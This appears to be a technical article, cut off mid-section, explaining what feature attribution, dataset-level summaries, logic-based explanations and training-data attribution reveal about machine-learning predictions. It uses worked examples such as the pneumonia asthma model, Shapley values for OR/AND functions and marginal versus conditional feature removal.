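# What feature attribution and dataset-level explanations reveal about the reasons for a model's predictions

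## What explanation tools compute, and what their results can be about

Machine-learning models turn inputs into a prediction, such as a patient's risk of death or an applicant's chance of repaying a loan. Many of the most accurate models combine their inputs in ways too complex for a person to follow, so researchers have built tools that summarise how these models behave. Feature attribution gives each input, or feature, a number for its part in a prediction. Other tools describe a model's behaviour over many cases, with an importance ranking or an average curve. Some people use the results to check a model for mistakes. Others use them to learn what drives a disease or a market, which requires a different kind of knowledge. A medical case that predates most of these tools shows how much the two kinds of knowledge can differ.

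### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s a research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One method produced readable if-then rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could read. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that the team was certain the networks had learned the same pattern, and decided against using them on patients. The team could have fixed the asthma problem, but had no way to find out which other patterns of this kind the networks contained.

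Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a model that a person can read. The data covered 14,199 pneumonia patients with 46 features each, and 10.86% of the patients had died. The model is a sum of terms:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ hⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ hⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Here xⱼ is the patient's value for feature j, hⱼ is a curve that converts this value into risk points, hⱼₖ does the same for a pair of features, and β₀ is a constant that sets the baseline. The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of death divided by the chance of survival, so each extra point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. The model scored 0.857 on a standard measure of accuracy, the probability that it ranks a patient who died above one who survived. Logistic regression scored 0.843 and a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, scored 0.846, so the readable model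 was no less accurate than either.

The asthma term was negative. The model is only this sum, so anyone can look the term up. Because the term is part of the model, it is a faithful explanation, meaning that it accurately describes what the model does.

The negative term for asthma can be read as a claim about the model, the data or the world. It is true that asthma lowers the model's score, and that patients with asthma in the data died less often than other patients. But a doctor who concludes that asthma protects against pneumonia, so that these patients can safely go home, is making a claim about the world. That claim is false according to the physicians on the project, who regarded asthma as a serious risk factor.

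They explained that patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and that this prompt, aggressive treatment lowered their death rate below that of other patients. A later account, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017), adds that such patients probably also watch their breathing more closely and seek help sooner. If a hospital had used the score to decide whom to send home, it would have denied patients with asthma the care that had made their scores low.

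This explanation is plausible, but it is the physicians' inference, and we cannot confirm it from the dataset because none of the 46 features records how intensively the hospital treated a patient. Cleveland Clinic's *Asthma associated with decreased sepsis related mortality* uses US hospital discharge records from 2012 to compare 23,386 patients with asthma and 203,603 without, all in hospital with pneumonia, a urinary tract infection or a skin infection. After statistical adjustment, the patients with asthma had 0.41 times the odds of dying in hospital. They also had 0.80 times the odds of entering intensive care, which somewhat complicates the physicians' explanation. Perhaps doctors admit people with asthma when they are less ill, which would explain both results. These figures do not refute the older account, because the 2012 patients were treated in a later era of medicine and had a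 wider range of infections. But they show that several explanations fit the same pattern of deaths, and the model's asthma term would look the same under all of them.

Whether the negative term is a fault depends on how the model is used. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care should keep the term because it improves the forecast. The term is dangerous in admission decisions, and Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting it or redrawing it by hand. They also found negative terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and suspected the same cause.

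### Explaining one prediction

Most models are not written as a readable sum, so people use tools to explain them. In general, a predictive model is a function f that takes the features of a case, x = (x₁, …, xₚ), and returns a number f(x). Training selects f so that its outputs are close to the recorded outcomes y in a dataset. After training, f stays fixed, and an explanation tool typically feeds it altered inputs and measures the output. A local explanation concerns the prediction for a single case.

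The best-known local method borrows from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the winnings of a team among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the rule to features under the name SHAP. Begin with no information about the case, so that the best guess is the model's average prediction. Then reveal the features one at a time and note how far the expected prediction moves at each step. The size of a step usually depends on what came before it, so the method averages over every possible order. For feature j the result is

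φⱼ = Σ w(S) · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)], with w(S) = |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out j. The term v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known, so the bracket measures how much the expected prediction changes when j is also known. Here |S| is the number of features in S, p is the total number of features, and ! denotes a factorial. The weight w(S) is the fraction of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before j.

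Suppose a model predicts the risk of death from two features, age and asthma. It predicts 20% for old patients without asthma, 10% for old patients with asthma, 4% for young patients without it, and 2% for young patients with it. If the four kinds of patient are equally common, the average prediction is 9%. For an old patient with asthma, revealing age first raises the expected prediction from 9% to 15%, and revealing asthma then lowers it to 10%. In the opposite order, asthma lowers it from 9% to 6%, and age then raises it to 10%. Age's attribution is the average of +6 and +4, which is +5 percentage points, and asthma's is the average of −5 and −3, which is −4.

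| Patient | Prediction | Shapley value of age | Shapley value of asthma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, asthma | 10% | +5 | −4 |
| Old, no asthma | 20% | +7 | +4 |
| Young, asthma | 2% | −5 | −2 |
| Young, no asthma | 4% | −7 | +2 |

In each row, the two values add up to the difference between that patient's prediction and the average of 9%. A feature can also receive credit when it is absent. Patients without asthma, for example, get a positive value for asthma because their predictions are higher than the model's prediction for an average patient of their age.

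Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores sum to the prediction, measured from the baseline. A feature missing from the input gets zero. And if a model changes so that a feature contributes the same or more, whatever the other inputs are, its score does not fall. But the theorem applies to a given function v, and v depends on how one treats the features outside S as unknown, a choice that can change the scores. Shapley values are also hard to compute, since the number of sets doubles with each added feature. For models made of decision trees, *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that computes exact values without this doubling.

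In a purely additive model, like the pneumonia model but without the paired terms, the Shapley value φⱼ equals the feature's own term hⱼ(xⱼ) minus that term's average, provided that unknown features take values drawn independently of the known ones. SHAP would thus have reported the negative asthma term correctly, but it would have given no information about intensive care.

LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, generates many altered versions of a case, for instance by deleting words from a text, and records the model's prediction for each one. It then fits a linear model to these predictions, using only a few features and giving more weight to versions that resemble the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. The method assumes that a linear approximation is good enough near the case, and Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge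 that this may not hold for a strongly curved model.

One of their examples has the same structure as the asthma case. A classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" reached 94% accuracy on messages outside its training set. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. The model used the word and the data contained the association, but no one would take the word as a sign of atheism in a message from anywhere else. Most readers spot this at once because they know what the words mean, but they often have no such knowledge about a blood test or a gene.

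### Summaries over a dataset

A dataset-level explanation describes how a model behaves over many cases. The simplest way to get one from SHAP is to average the size of a feature's scores, ignoring their sign:

Iⱼ = (1/n) Σ |φⱼ(xᵢ)|

where n is the number of cases and φⱼ(xᵢ) is the Shapley value of feature j in case i. Sorting the features by Iⱼ gives the familiar importance ranking. In the invented example age scores 6 and asthma scores 3, so age ranks first. The ranking drops the direction of each effect, and it cannot separate a feature that matters a little to everyone from one that matters enormously to a few people. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues therefore also plot one dot per person. In a model of mortality among 14,407 Americans, their plots revealed medical measurements with a low overall rank and very large scores for a small number of individuals.

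Partial dependence answers a different question, namely how the average prediction changes with the value of a feature. To compute it, set feature j to a value a in every case, leave everything else as it was, and average the predictions:

PDⱼ(a) = (1/n) Σ f(a, zᵢ)

where zᵢ stands for the values of all the other features in case i. In the example, partial dependence is 6% with asthma and 12% without. Repeating the calculation for many values of a gives a curve. Like any average, the curve can conceal that a feature works differently in different groups.

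Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, show such a curve for a random forest that predicts heart disease from 13 features, using a dataset of 270 patients. The average predicted risk climbs steeply between the ages of 52 and 60, as one would expect, but falls between 30 and 43. The curve describes the model's behaviour correctly, but a reader who took it as medical fact would conclude that the risk of heart disease falls in one's thirties. Wright and colleagues offer two reasons for the dip. The dataset has few patients under 40, and the young people in it had more heart disease than young people in general, most likely because of how the study selected its patients. *Introduction to Dataset-level Exploration*, a chapter of an online textbook, states that such summaries inform about a population on the assumption that the cases are a representative sample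 of it.

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature. Shuffle the column of values for feature j, so that each case receives another case's value, and see how much the error grows:

PIⱼ = eⱼ − e, with e = (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The function L measures how far the prediction for case i is from the true outcome yᵢ, e is the average error on the original data, and eⱼ is the same average after the shuffle. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the idea for random forests in 2001. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) extends it to any model and uses the ratio of the two errors instead of the difference. A ratio of 2 means shuffling the feature doubles the error, and a ratio of 1 means the model's accuracy does not depend on the feature. In the heart disease example, shuffling the number of major blood vessels visible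 on an X-ray test raised the classification error by about 87%, more than for any other feature.

Of the measures described here, only permutation importance uses the true outcomes. SHAP scores for a prediction and partial dependence use only the model and some feature values, so they would be the same even if every recorded outcome were wrong, as long as f did not change. Even permutation importance describes only one particular model. Fisher and colleagues stress that another model may predict equally well while relying on quite different features. Because statisticians use "importance" for inference as well as prediction, they instead write "model reliance" to mean how much a model relies on a feature for its accuracy.

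### Describing data without a model

One can summarise a dataset without a predictive model, for example by comparing the death rates of patients with and without asthma, or by running a clustering algorithm, which groups cases with similar feature values. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) distinguishes statistics of a dataset from statistics of a function. A statistic of a dataset takes in a table of numbers and returns something simpler, such as a mean. A statistic of a function takes in a whole function f, together with a distribution of data and often a particular case, and returns something simpler. SHAP and LIME compute statistics of a function. Their results depend on data, since v(S) is an average over cases, but they summarise f.

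A finding about a model can look like a finding about the people in its data. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues cluster people in their mortality study by SHAP values instead of raw measurements, and obtain groups whose members have similar predicted risk for similar reasons. These groups are arguably more useful than those from ordinary clustering, which doesn't account for which measurements matter for survival. But they depend on the model f, so if f has picked up a quirk of the sample, that quirk will affect who is grouped together.

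### Association and intervention

We need more terms to discuss claims about the world. Two variables are associated when knowing one helps predict the other, as asthma and survival were in the pneumonia data. Intervening on a variable X, written do(X = x), means setting it to the value x from outside rather than observing that it has that value. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them associated even if neither affects the other.

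If the physicians were right, a diagram with four variables can represent the pneumonia case: asthma, severity (how ill the patient is on arrival), care and death. Arrows run from asthma and severity to care, because doctors treat asthmatic and severely ill patients more aggressively. Asthma, severity and care each also have an arrow to death. Asthma therefore affects the risk of death by two routes. It raises the risk directly and lowers it through care, by enough that asthma is associated with a lower overall risk in the data. Care is a step on the path from asthma to death, not a confounder of the two, since it does not cause asthma. Severity does confound care and death, because the sickest patients get the most treatment and also die most often. This can make intensive care look deadly in raw figures.

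A structural causal model turns the arrows into equations:

care = g(asthma, severity, u)
death = k(asthma, severity, care, w)

where u and w stand for everything else that plays a part. The equations determine what an intervention would do. To find the effect of treating everyone at home, delete the first equation, put "outpatient" in place of care, and leave the second as it is. An admission decision turns on the death rate of patients with asthma under do(care = outpatient). The training data contained their death rate under the care that hospitals actually gave. These are different quantities, and a more accurate predictor of the latter can still be useless for the former.

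The diagram also shows that "asthma protects" is ambiguous. If a person were given asthma and the hospital's practices stayed the same, that person's chance of surviving pneumonia might well improve. But the hospital needed to know how patients with asthma fare without the extra care.

None of the formulas above contains a causal arrow or a do(·) on anything outside the model. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), most attribution methods compute associational quantities, which become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose that studies rarely state. But a model is also a mechanism. Anyone with access to it can set an input to a chosen value and observe the output, which is a kind of intervention, but on the model alone. For this reason, Zhao (2024) treats "explaining a machine" and "explaining the real world" as separate problems in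 a lecture.

One question, about the model, is whether attributions, rankings and curves identify what caused a prediction or only summarise how predictions vary with the inputs. A second question, about the world, is what follows when a researcher, doctor, company or court treats these results as facts about disease, customers or people and acts on them.

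## What counts as the reason for a prediction

A trained model is a causal system, since anyone who can run it can intervene on its inputs. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Tan and colleagues, 2020) treats the model as a structural causal model, with the features as causes, the layers of a network as intermediate steps and the prediction as the effect. We know the causal model's equations exactly, which is almost never true for a disease or a market.

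Such causes are causes only of the model's output. *Causality in Explainable AI*, a blog post from CHAI, a British research hub for AI in healthcare, describes a classifier that detects a type of brain cancer on scans. For one correct classification, an explanation tool highlighted the tumour. For another, it highlighted the patient's eyeball, which had caused the classification but not the cancer.

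"The eyeball produced this label" can still be a faithful explanation, since faithfulness concerns only what the model does. But nobody can check faithfulness without knowing what the explanation claims, and "the reason for the prediction" can mean at least four things:

- Necessity: without this feature's value, the output would have been different.
- Sufficiency: this value fixes the output, whatever the other features are.
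- Contribution: the feature accounts for a share of the output, such as a Shapley value.
- Internal computation: the model went through these steps to get from the inputs to the output.

### A model with two inputs

These meanings of "reason" lead to different answers even for the model f = x₁ OR x₂, which outputs 1 if at least one input is 1 and 0 otherwise, like a fire alarm wired to two smoke detectors. Suppose both detectors have gone off, so x₁ = x₂ = 1 and the output is 1.

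Changing x₁ to 0 leaves the output at f(0, 1) = 1, so x₁ is not necessary. Keeping x₁ at 1 makes the output 1 for either value of x₂, so x₁ is sufficient. The same is true of x₂.

The contribution depends on how we treat an unknown input. If each input is an independent fair coin, three of the four possible pairs give an output of 1. The expected output is therefore v(∅) = 0.75 when we know neither input, and 1 once we know that either of them is 1. The Shapley value averages over the two orders:

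φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({2})] = ½(1 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.125

If we instead set unknown inputs to a baseline of 0, then v(∅) = f(0, 0) = 0 and the other three terms are still 1:

φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.5

By symmetry, x₂ gets the same scores. Both calculations are correct, but one explains how far the output lies above an average of 0.75, and the other how far it lies above 0.

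If the alarm instead sounds only when both detectors go off, its rule is x₁ AND x₂. When both inputs are again 1, each is necessary for the alarm and neither is sufficient, which is the reverse of the OR case.

| Model, both inputs 1 | Each input necessary? | Each input sufficient? | Shapley value, fair coins | Shapley value, baseline (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ OR x₂ | No | Yes | 0.125 | 0.5 |
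| x₁ AND x₂ | Yes | No | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 + 0.25x₁ + 0.25x₂ | Yes | No | 0.125 | 0.25 |

With the baseline, OR and AND get identical scores. With the fair coins, their scores differ, but OR gets the same 0.125 as the weighted sum in the last row, where each input is necessary for an output of exactly 1. So a reader who sees only the score cannot tell whether the feature was necessary or sufficient. This is partly because sets of features can also be necessary or sufficient. In the OR model, the two inputs are necessary as a pair although neither is necessary alone, and a list with one score per feature cannot record this.

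Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causation, which defines the causes of a particular event, also leaves the question open, because different versions give different answers. In the version that Mothilal and colleagues use, x₁ = 1 is a cause if changing it would change the output under some setting of the other inputs. It would when x₂ is 0, and the same reasoning applies to x₂, so each detector is a cause of the alarm. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) uses a later version, in which other inputs can be held only at their actual values. Since x₂ was 1, changing x₁ alone would not stop the alarm, and the smallest cause is the pair.

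Strobel and colleagues also consider inputs that affect one another, as when high expenses push an applicant's cash flow below zero. In 68.7% of their test cases, the prediction had more than one minimal cause, so an explanation that gives a single reason will often leave out others. In a case study on food assistance in the United States, ignoring the links between inputs more than doubled the median number of reported causes, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious according to the assumed causal diagram. The method needs such a diagram, and its exact search handled diagrams of up to about 28 variables within three minutes per case.

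### Joining scores to necessity and sufficiency

Shapley values are closer to sufficiency than to necessity. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, fix the features in a set S, redraw the others at random, and call the chance of getting the original output the probability of sufficiency. When a model outputs 0 or 1 and the prediction is 1, this probability equals v(S), so a Shapley value is the average amount by which a feature raises it. In the OR model, x₁ scores only 0.125 because the output would be 1 three times out of four with neither feature known. Knowing x₁ therefore adds 0.25 when x₂ is unknown and nothing when x₂ is already known.

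One can also search for a set of features that does well on both counts. The method in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) looks for a small set S that minimises

α · |f(x) − v(S)| + (1 − α) · |v(rest) − v(∅)|

where "rest" means all the features outside S. The first gap is small if S alone nearly reproduces the prediction, and the second is small if the prediction falls back to the average without S. In the OR model with fair coins, the set {x₁} has gaps of 0 and 0.25, while the pair has gaps of 0 and 0. If α = 1, so that only sufficiency counts, one detector is enough. For any smaller α the pair is better. The user still has to choose α.

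Mothilal and colleagues measured how often the features that LIME and SHAP rank highest are necessary or sufficient for a prediction. For 200 cases from each of three datasets on income and credit, they searched for altered versions of the case that would get the opposite prediction. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, changing only one of the top three produced the opposite prediction less than half the time, and often less than 30% of the time, while changing the other 17 together almost always did. This comparison is a little uneven, and few people would expect one of 20 inputs to settle a credit decision. On two of the datasets, holding a top feature fixed did almost nothing to prevent a different prediction. Higher-ranked features did tend to be more necessary, but on data like these, a reader who assumes that changing the "most important" feature will change the decision will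 usually be wrong.

Which notion to prefer depends on the task. In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) point out that an engineer needs to know which conditions are sufficient for a failure in order to reproduce it, and which are necessary for the failure in order to prevent it.

### Explanations with a logical guarantee

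Formal or logic-based explanation replaces averages with guarantees. An abductive explanation is a set S of features whose values guarantee the prediction:

for every input z with z_S = x_S, f(z) = f(x)

and which stops doing so if we drop any member. A contrastive explanation is a set of features that can change the prediction if we alter them and nothing else, again with no member to spare. In the OR model the abductive explanations are {x₁} and {x₂}, and the only contrastive explanation is {x₁, x₂}. In the AND model it is the other way round. Either collection determines the other, according to *Explainability is Not a Game*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, because the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every contrastive one. A feature that appears in none of them is irrelevant to the prediction.

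SHAP can give credit to an irrelevant feature. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe a model that outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it outputs −0.5 if x₂ = 0 and 1.5 if x₂ = 1. For the case (1, 1), the value of x₁ guarantees the output, and changing x₂ alone never alters it. With fair coins, the expected outputs are v(∅) = 0.75, v({1}) = 1, v({2}) = 1.25 and v({1, 2}) = 1, which gives

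φ₁ = ½(1 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1.25) = 0
φ₂ = ½(1.25 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25

The feature that decides the output scores zero, while the irrelevant feature receives all the attribution. Létoffé and colleagues conclude that SHAP is flawed and that researchers should reassess the most significant findings that rest on it. A fair objection is that they define "misleading" as disagreement with logical relevance, which Shapley values do not measure. If x₁ is unknown, learning that x₂ = 1 raises the expected output, and the score of 0.25 reflects this. The example does refute the common reading of a zero score as "this feature did not matter".

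Such disagreements are common in small functions. *Explainability is Not a Game* covers every non-constant yes-or-no function of four yes-or-no inputs and reports at least one kind of misleading score in more than 99% of them. None of these functions showed the complete reversal seen in the example above.

Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping Shapley's formula but setting v(S) to 1 if S guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. In their example, x₁ then correctly scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. But each input scores 0.5 in both the OR and the AND model, so these scores also fail to distinguish necessity from sufficiency. They compared the two kinds of score on eleven datasets by measuring how much the top five features overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers to 0 on images of handwritten digits. They summarize the results as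 showing essentially no correlation, which describes the larger datasets much better than the small ones.

Finding the smallest sufficient set is intractable for neural networks in general, as *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes, although methods such as *FAME* (2026) now produce guaranteed explanations for medium and large networks. The sets are also often too big to be useful. In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia (2026) cite psychological research finding that people can keep track of only four or five interacting variables. Like several other researchers, they therefore look for small sets that fix the prediction with high probability. These sets don't guarantee the prediction, and the answer again depends on how one draws the unknown features.

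### The same function by different steps

None of these sets or scores depends on how the model arrives at its output. Consider two programs for the OR function. Program A reads x₁ and, if it is 1, outputs 1 and stops. If x₁ is 0, it reads x₂ and outputs that value. Program B does the same but starts with x₂. When both inputs are 1, each program reads only the input it starts with. "x₁" is then a good answer to the question of what led program A to its output, and "x₂" is a bad one.

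Yet with fair coins, both inputs have a Shapley value of 0.125 in both programs. A Shapley value is a sum of differences in v, and v is an average of outputs, so two programs with the same output for every input must have the same Shapley values, provided that we treat unknown features the same way in both.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, made this property a requirement and named it implementation invariance. Their own method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x and adds up how sensitive the output is to each feature on the way:

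IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xⱼ dt

They tested it on two small networks, where ReLU(a) means the larger of a and 0:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The expressions inside the outer brackets differ only when x₁ is below 1, where both networks output 0, so f and g are the same function. For the input (3, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in both networks. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods that pass credit backwards through the network layer by layer, give different scores for f and g. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that SHAP satisfies the axiom.

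The axiom does not determine how to divide credit among the inputs. The function min(x₁, x₂), for example, returns the smaller of two inputs. At (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley value assigns ½ to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

Their argument for invariance is that attribution assigns credit for the output to the inputs, and this task is defined without reference to how the network computes one from the other. Large networks can also represent the same function with many different parameter settings, and training may end at any of these by chance. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) adds that without the axiom, the scores may reflect unimportant details of a network's structure.

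Others want the information that the axiom rules out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it reproduces the model's outputs, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match those inside the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, similarly concludes that input attribution is useful for triage, debugging and first audits, but insufficient where people need an explanation of the internal computation.

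Much of this disagreement arises because people need explanations for different purposes. If two programs agree on every possible input, they treat every loan applicant identically, and what an applicant could change to get a different decision depends only on the function. An engineer who wants to repair the model also needs to know the steps it uses, because deleting the line that reads x₁ has different effects in A and in B. An auditor who has tried only some of the inputs needs to know the steps too, because two models can agree on every tested case and differ elsewhere, and the steps may be the only warning. Those two models are different functions, so the axiom does not require them to have equal scores, but an auditor who looks only at the tested cases may be unable to tell them apart.

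A network may also not have a single set of steps to report. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), researchers trained a small network to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found many different parts of the network that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of each part. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that, under mild conditions, every neural network implements every algorithm if there is no limit on how one translates between the network's internal states and the algorithm's steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi nevertheless argue that each model has a unique underlying explanation. At the least, a claim about a network's steps has to state which translations it allows.

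Applying attribution to the inside of a network does not remove the difficulty. Researchers can score how strongly each internal part influenced the next and draw the result as a graph, but *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out that nobody can compute the model's output from that graph alone. The graph shows the strength of each influence but not the rule by which one part determines another.

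### Training examples as causes of the model

A prediction also depends on the model's training data. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats features, training examples and internal components as three things to which the same output can be attributed. Researchers usually judge whether a training example was necessary by asking how the model would behave if it had been trained without that example.

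Influence functions, which come from robust statistics, estimate the answer without retraining. If L is the error on one example and θ stands for the model's parameters, removing z from n training examples changes the error on a test case z′ by approximately

(1/n) ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L is the direction in parameter space in which an example's error grows fastest, and the matrix H describes how the average training error curves around θ. Roughly, z has a large influence if training on it moved the parameters in a direction that strongly affects the error on z′.

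Leaving out one example at a time has the same OR problem. If two near-identical examples each teach the model the same fact, removing either one changes nothing, so both appear to have no influence. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that the method tends to miss the effects of groups and that the measured effect is highly sensitive to chance in retraining. Checking the estimates therefore takes many training runs. To measure the effects of just 50 training examples on the language model GPT2-small, *LoRIF* (2026) trained 51 models from each of 50 random starting points, for a total of 2,550 runs.

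Estimates have recently become much better for the narrower question of how one specific model's output depends on its training data. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that nothing in training is left to chance, and then calculates how the output responds to the weight of each example through the entire training run. Its predictions almost perfectly matched the results of removing data and retraining. Earlier methods predicted what a training procedure would produce on average.

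This accuracy requires a separate calculation for each output being explained, and each one takes about as much compute as training the model, according to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026). The calculation also works only if small changes in the data affect training smoothly, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that the validity of the scores depends on the training recipe. Methods that need less compute remain in use, but they may disagree with one another. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone making a claim about whose data influenced a model could pick the method that supports it.

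## Two ways of leaving a feature out, and the different answers they give

A Shapley value is an average of differences in v(S), the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. A trained model needs a value for every input, so to get v(S), people replace the missing values with stand-ins, run the model on each completed case and average the outputs. In the fire alarm example, using coin flips as stand-ins gave different scores from using zeros. With real data, people usually take the missing values from other cases, and there are two main rules for choosing them.

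Marginal removal borrows from any case, whatever the known features are:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

Here R is the set of features outside S, x_S holds the known values of the case being explained, and X_R holds the values of the other features in a randomly chosen case. Conditional removal borrows only from cases that share the known values:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Suppose we know that a patient is 80 and need to fill in the number of medicines they take. Marginal removal uses the number from a patient of any age, while conditional removal uses the number from another 80-year-old.

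As Sarpong and Commey note, the two rules agree only if the features are independent. They agreed in the example of age and asthma because its four kinds of patient were equally common. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule, but their software approximated it with the marginal rule by assuming that features are independent. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls the marginal rule the most common.

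### An unused feature that receives credit

Let X₁ and X₂ be normally distributed features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let their correlation be 0.8. The model is f = x₁, so it does not use x₂. We want to explain its prediction when both features equal 1. The prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0, which leaves a difference of 1 to divide between the features.

Under both rules v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = 1 and v({1, 2}) = 1. They differ only on v({2}), the expected value of X₁ when we know that x₂ = 1. Marginal removal averages X₁ over all cases and gets 0. Conditional removal averages it over cases with x₂ = 1, where the mean of X₁ is 0.8. The marginal scores are

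φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1
φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

and the conditional scores are

φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.8) = 0.6
φ₂ = ½(0.8 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.4

The unused feature gets 40% of the credit because knowing x₂ helps us guess x₁, which determines the prediction. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) derive the general result for a linear model that uses only one of two features. The unused feature receives half of the prediction we would expect if we knew only that feature's value, here half of 0.8. Its score can also be negative. If x₂ were −1 instead of 1, the prediction would still be 1, but the conditional scores would be 1.4 for x₁ and −0.4 for x₂.

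Suppose the model belongs to a lender, x₁ is the wealth of the applicant's postcode, and x₂ is the applicant's income. The score depends only on the postcode. An applicant who is one standard deviation above average on both gets a score of 1. Marginal removal attributes all of it to the postcode, while conditional removal attributes 0.4 to income. The applicant would have received the same score with a different income in the same postcode, but someone shown the conditional result might conclude that the lender had taken their income into account.

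But a regulator might want to know about features that a model doesn't use. Lenders have used neighbourhood as a stand-in for race, a practice known as redlining. If x₂ recorded the applicant's ethnic group, its marginal score of 0 would correctly show that the model ignores it, while its conditional score would show that the lender's scores differ systematically between groups.

### The case for marginal removal

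Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that marginal removal is the right rule, and not merely a convenient approximation. Their argument depends on separating a real quantity, such as a person's income, from the number in the model's input field. The two are normally equal, but anyone with access to the model can type in another number. Changing the income field has no effect on the postcode field, even if income and postcode affect each other in real life. If we fix the fields in S and leave the others to vary as they usually do, the expected output is

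E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

where Y is the model's output. The right-hand side is marginal removal.

Conditional removal corresponds to observing inputs rather than intervening on them. Someone who learns that an applicant has a high income will also revise their guess about the postcode, and so about the score, although nobody has changed any input. Janzing and colleagues regard the resulting credit as a mistake. Their argument relies on only one causal fact, that the inputs determine the output. They stress that "output" here means the model's prediction, not the real outcome it is meant to predict.

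The conditional score of 0.4 is consistent with the theorem that guarantees a score of zero for features that contribute nothing, because, as Janzing and colleagues explain, the guarantee applies to v, not f. Under conditional removal, v changes when x₂ becomes known, so x₂ contributes to v even though f never uses it.

They also compared the rules numerically on linear models, using simulated data and measurements from smartphone sensors. They took βⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]) as the correct score, where βⱼ is the feature's coefficient, and the marginal scores came closer to it. But this formula is exactly what marginal removal gives for a linear model, so the experiment can't show which rule is right, only how large the gap between them can be.

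### Impossible cases

The main objection to marginal removal is that it runs the model on cases that could not occur. In the lender example, applicants from a postcode with x₁ = 1 have an average income of 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Only about 0.1% of them have an income below −1. Marginal removal draws incomes from all applicants, so about 16% of the cases it makes up for this postcode have an income that low.

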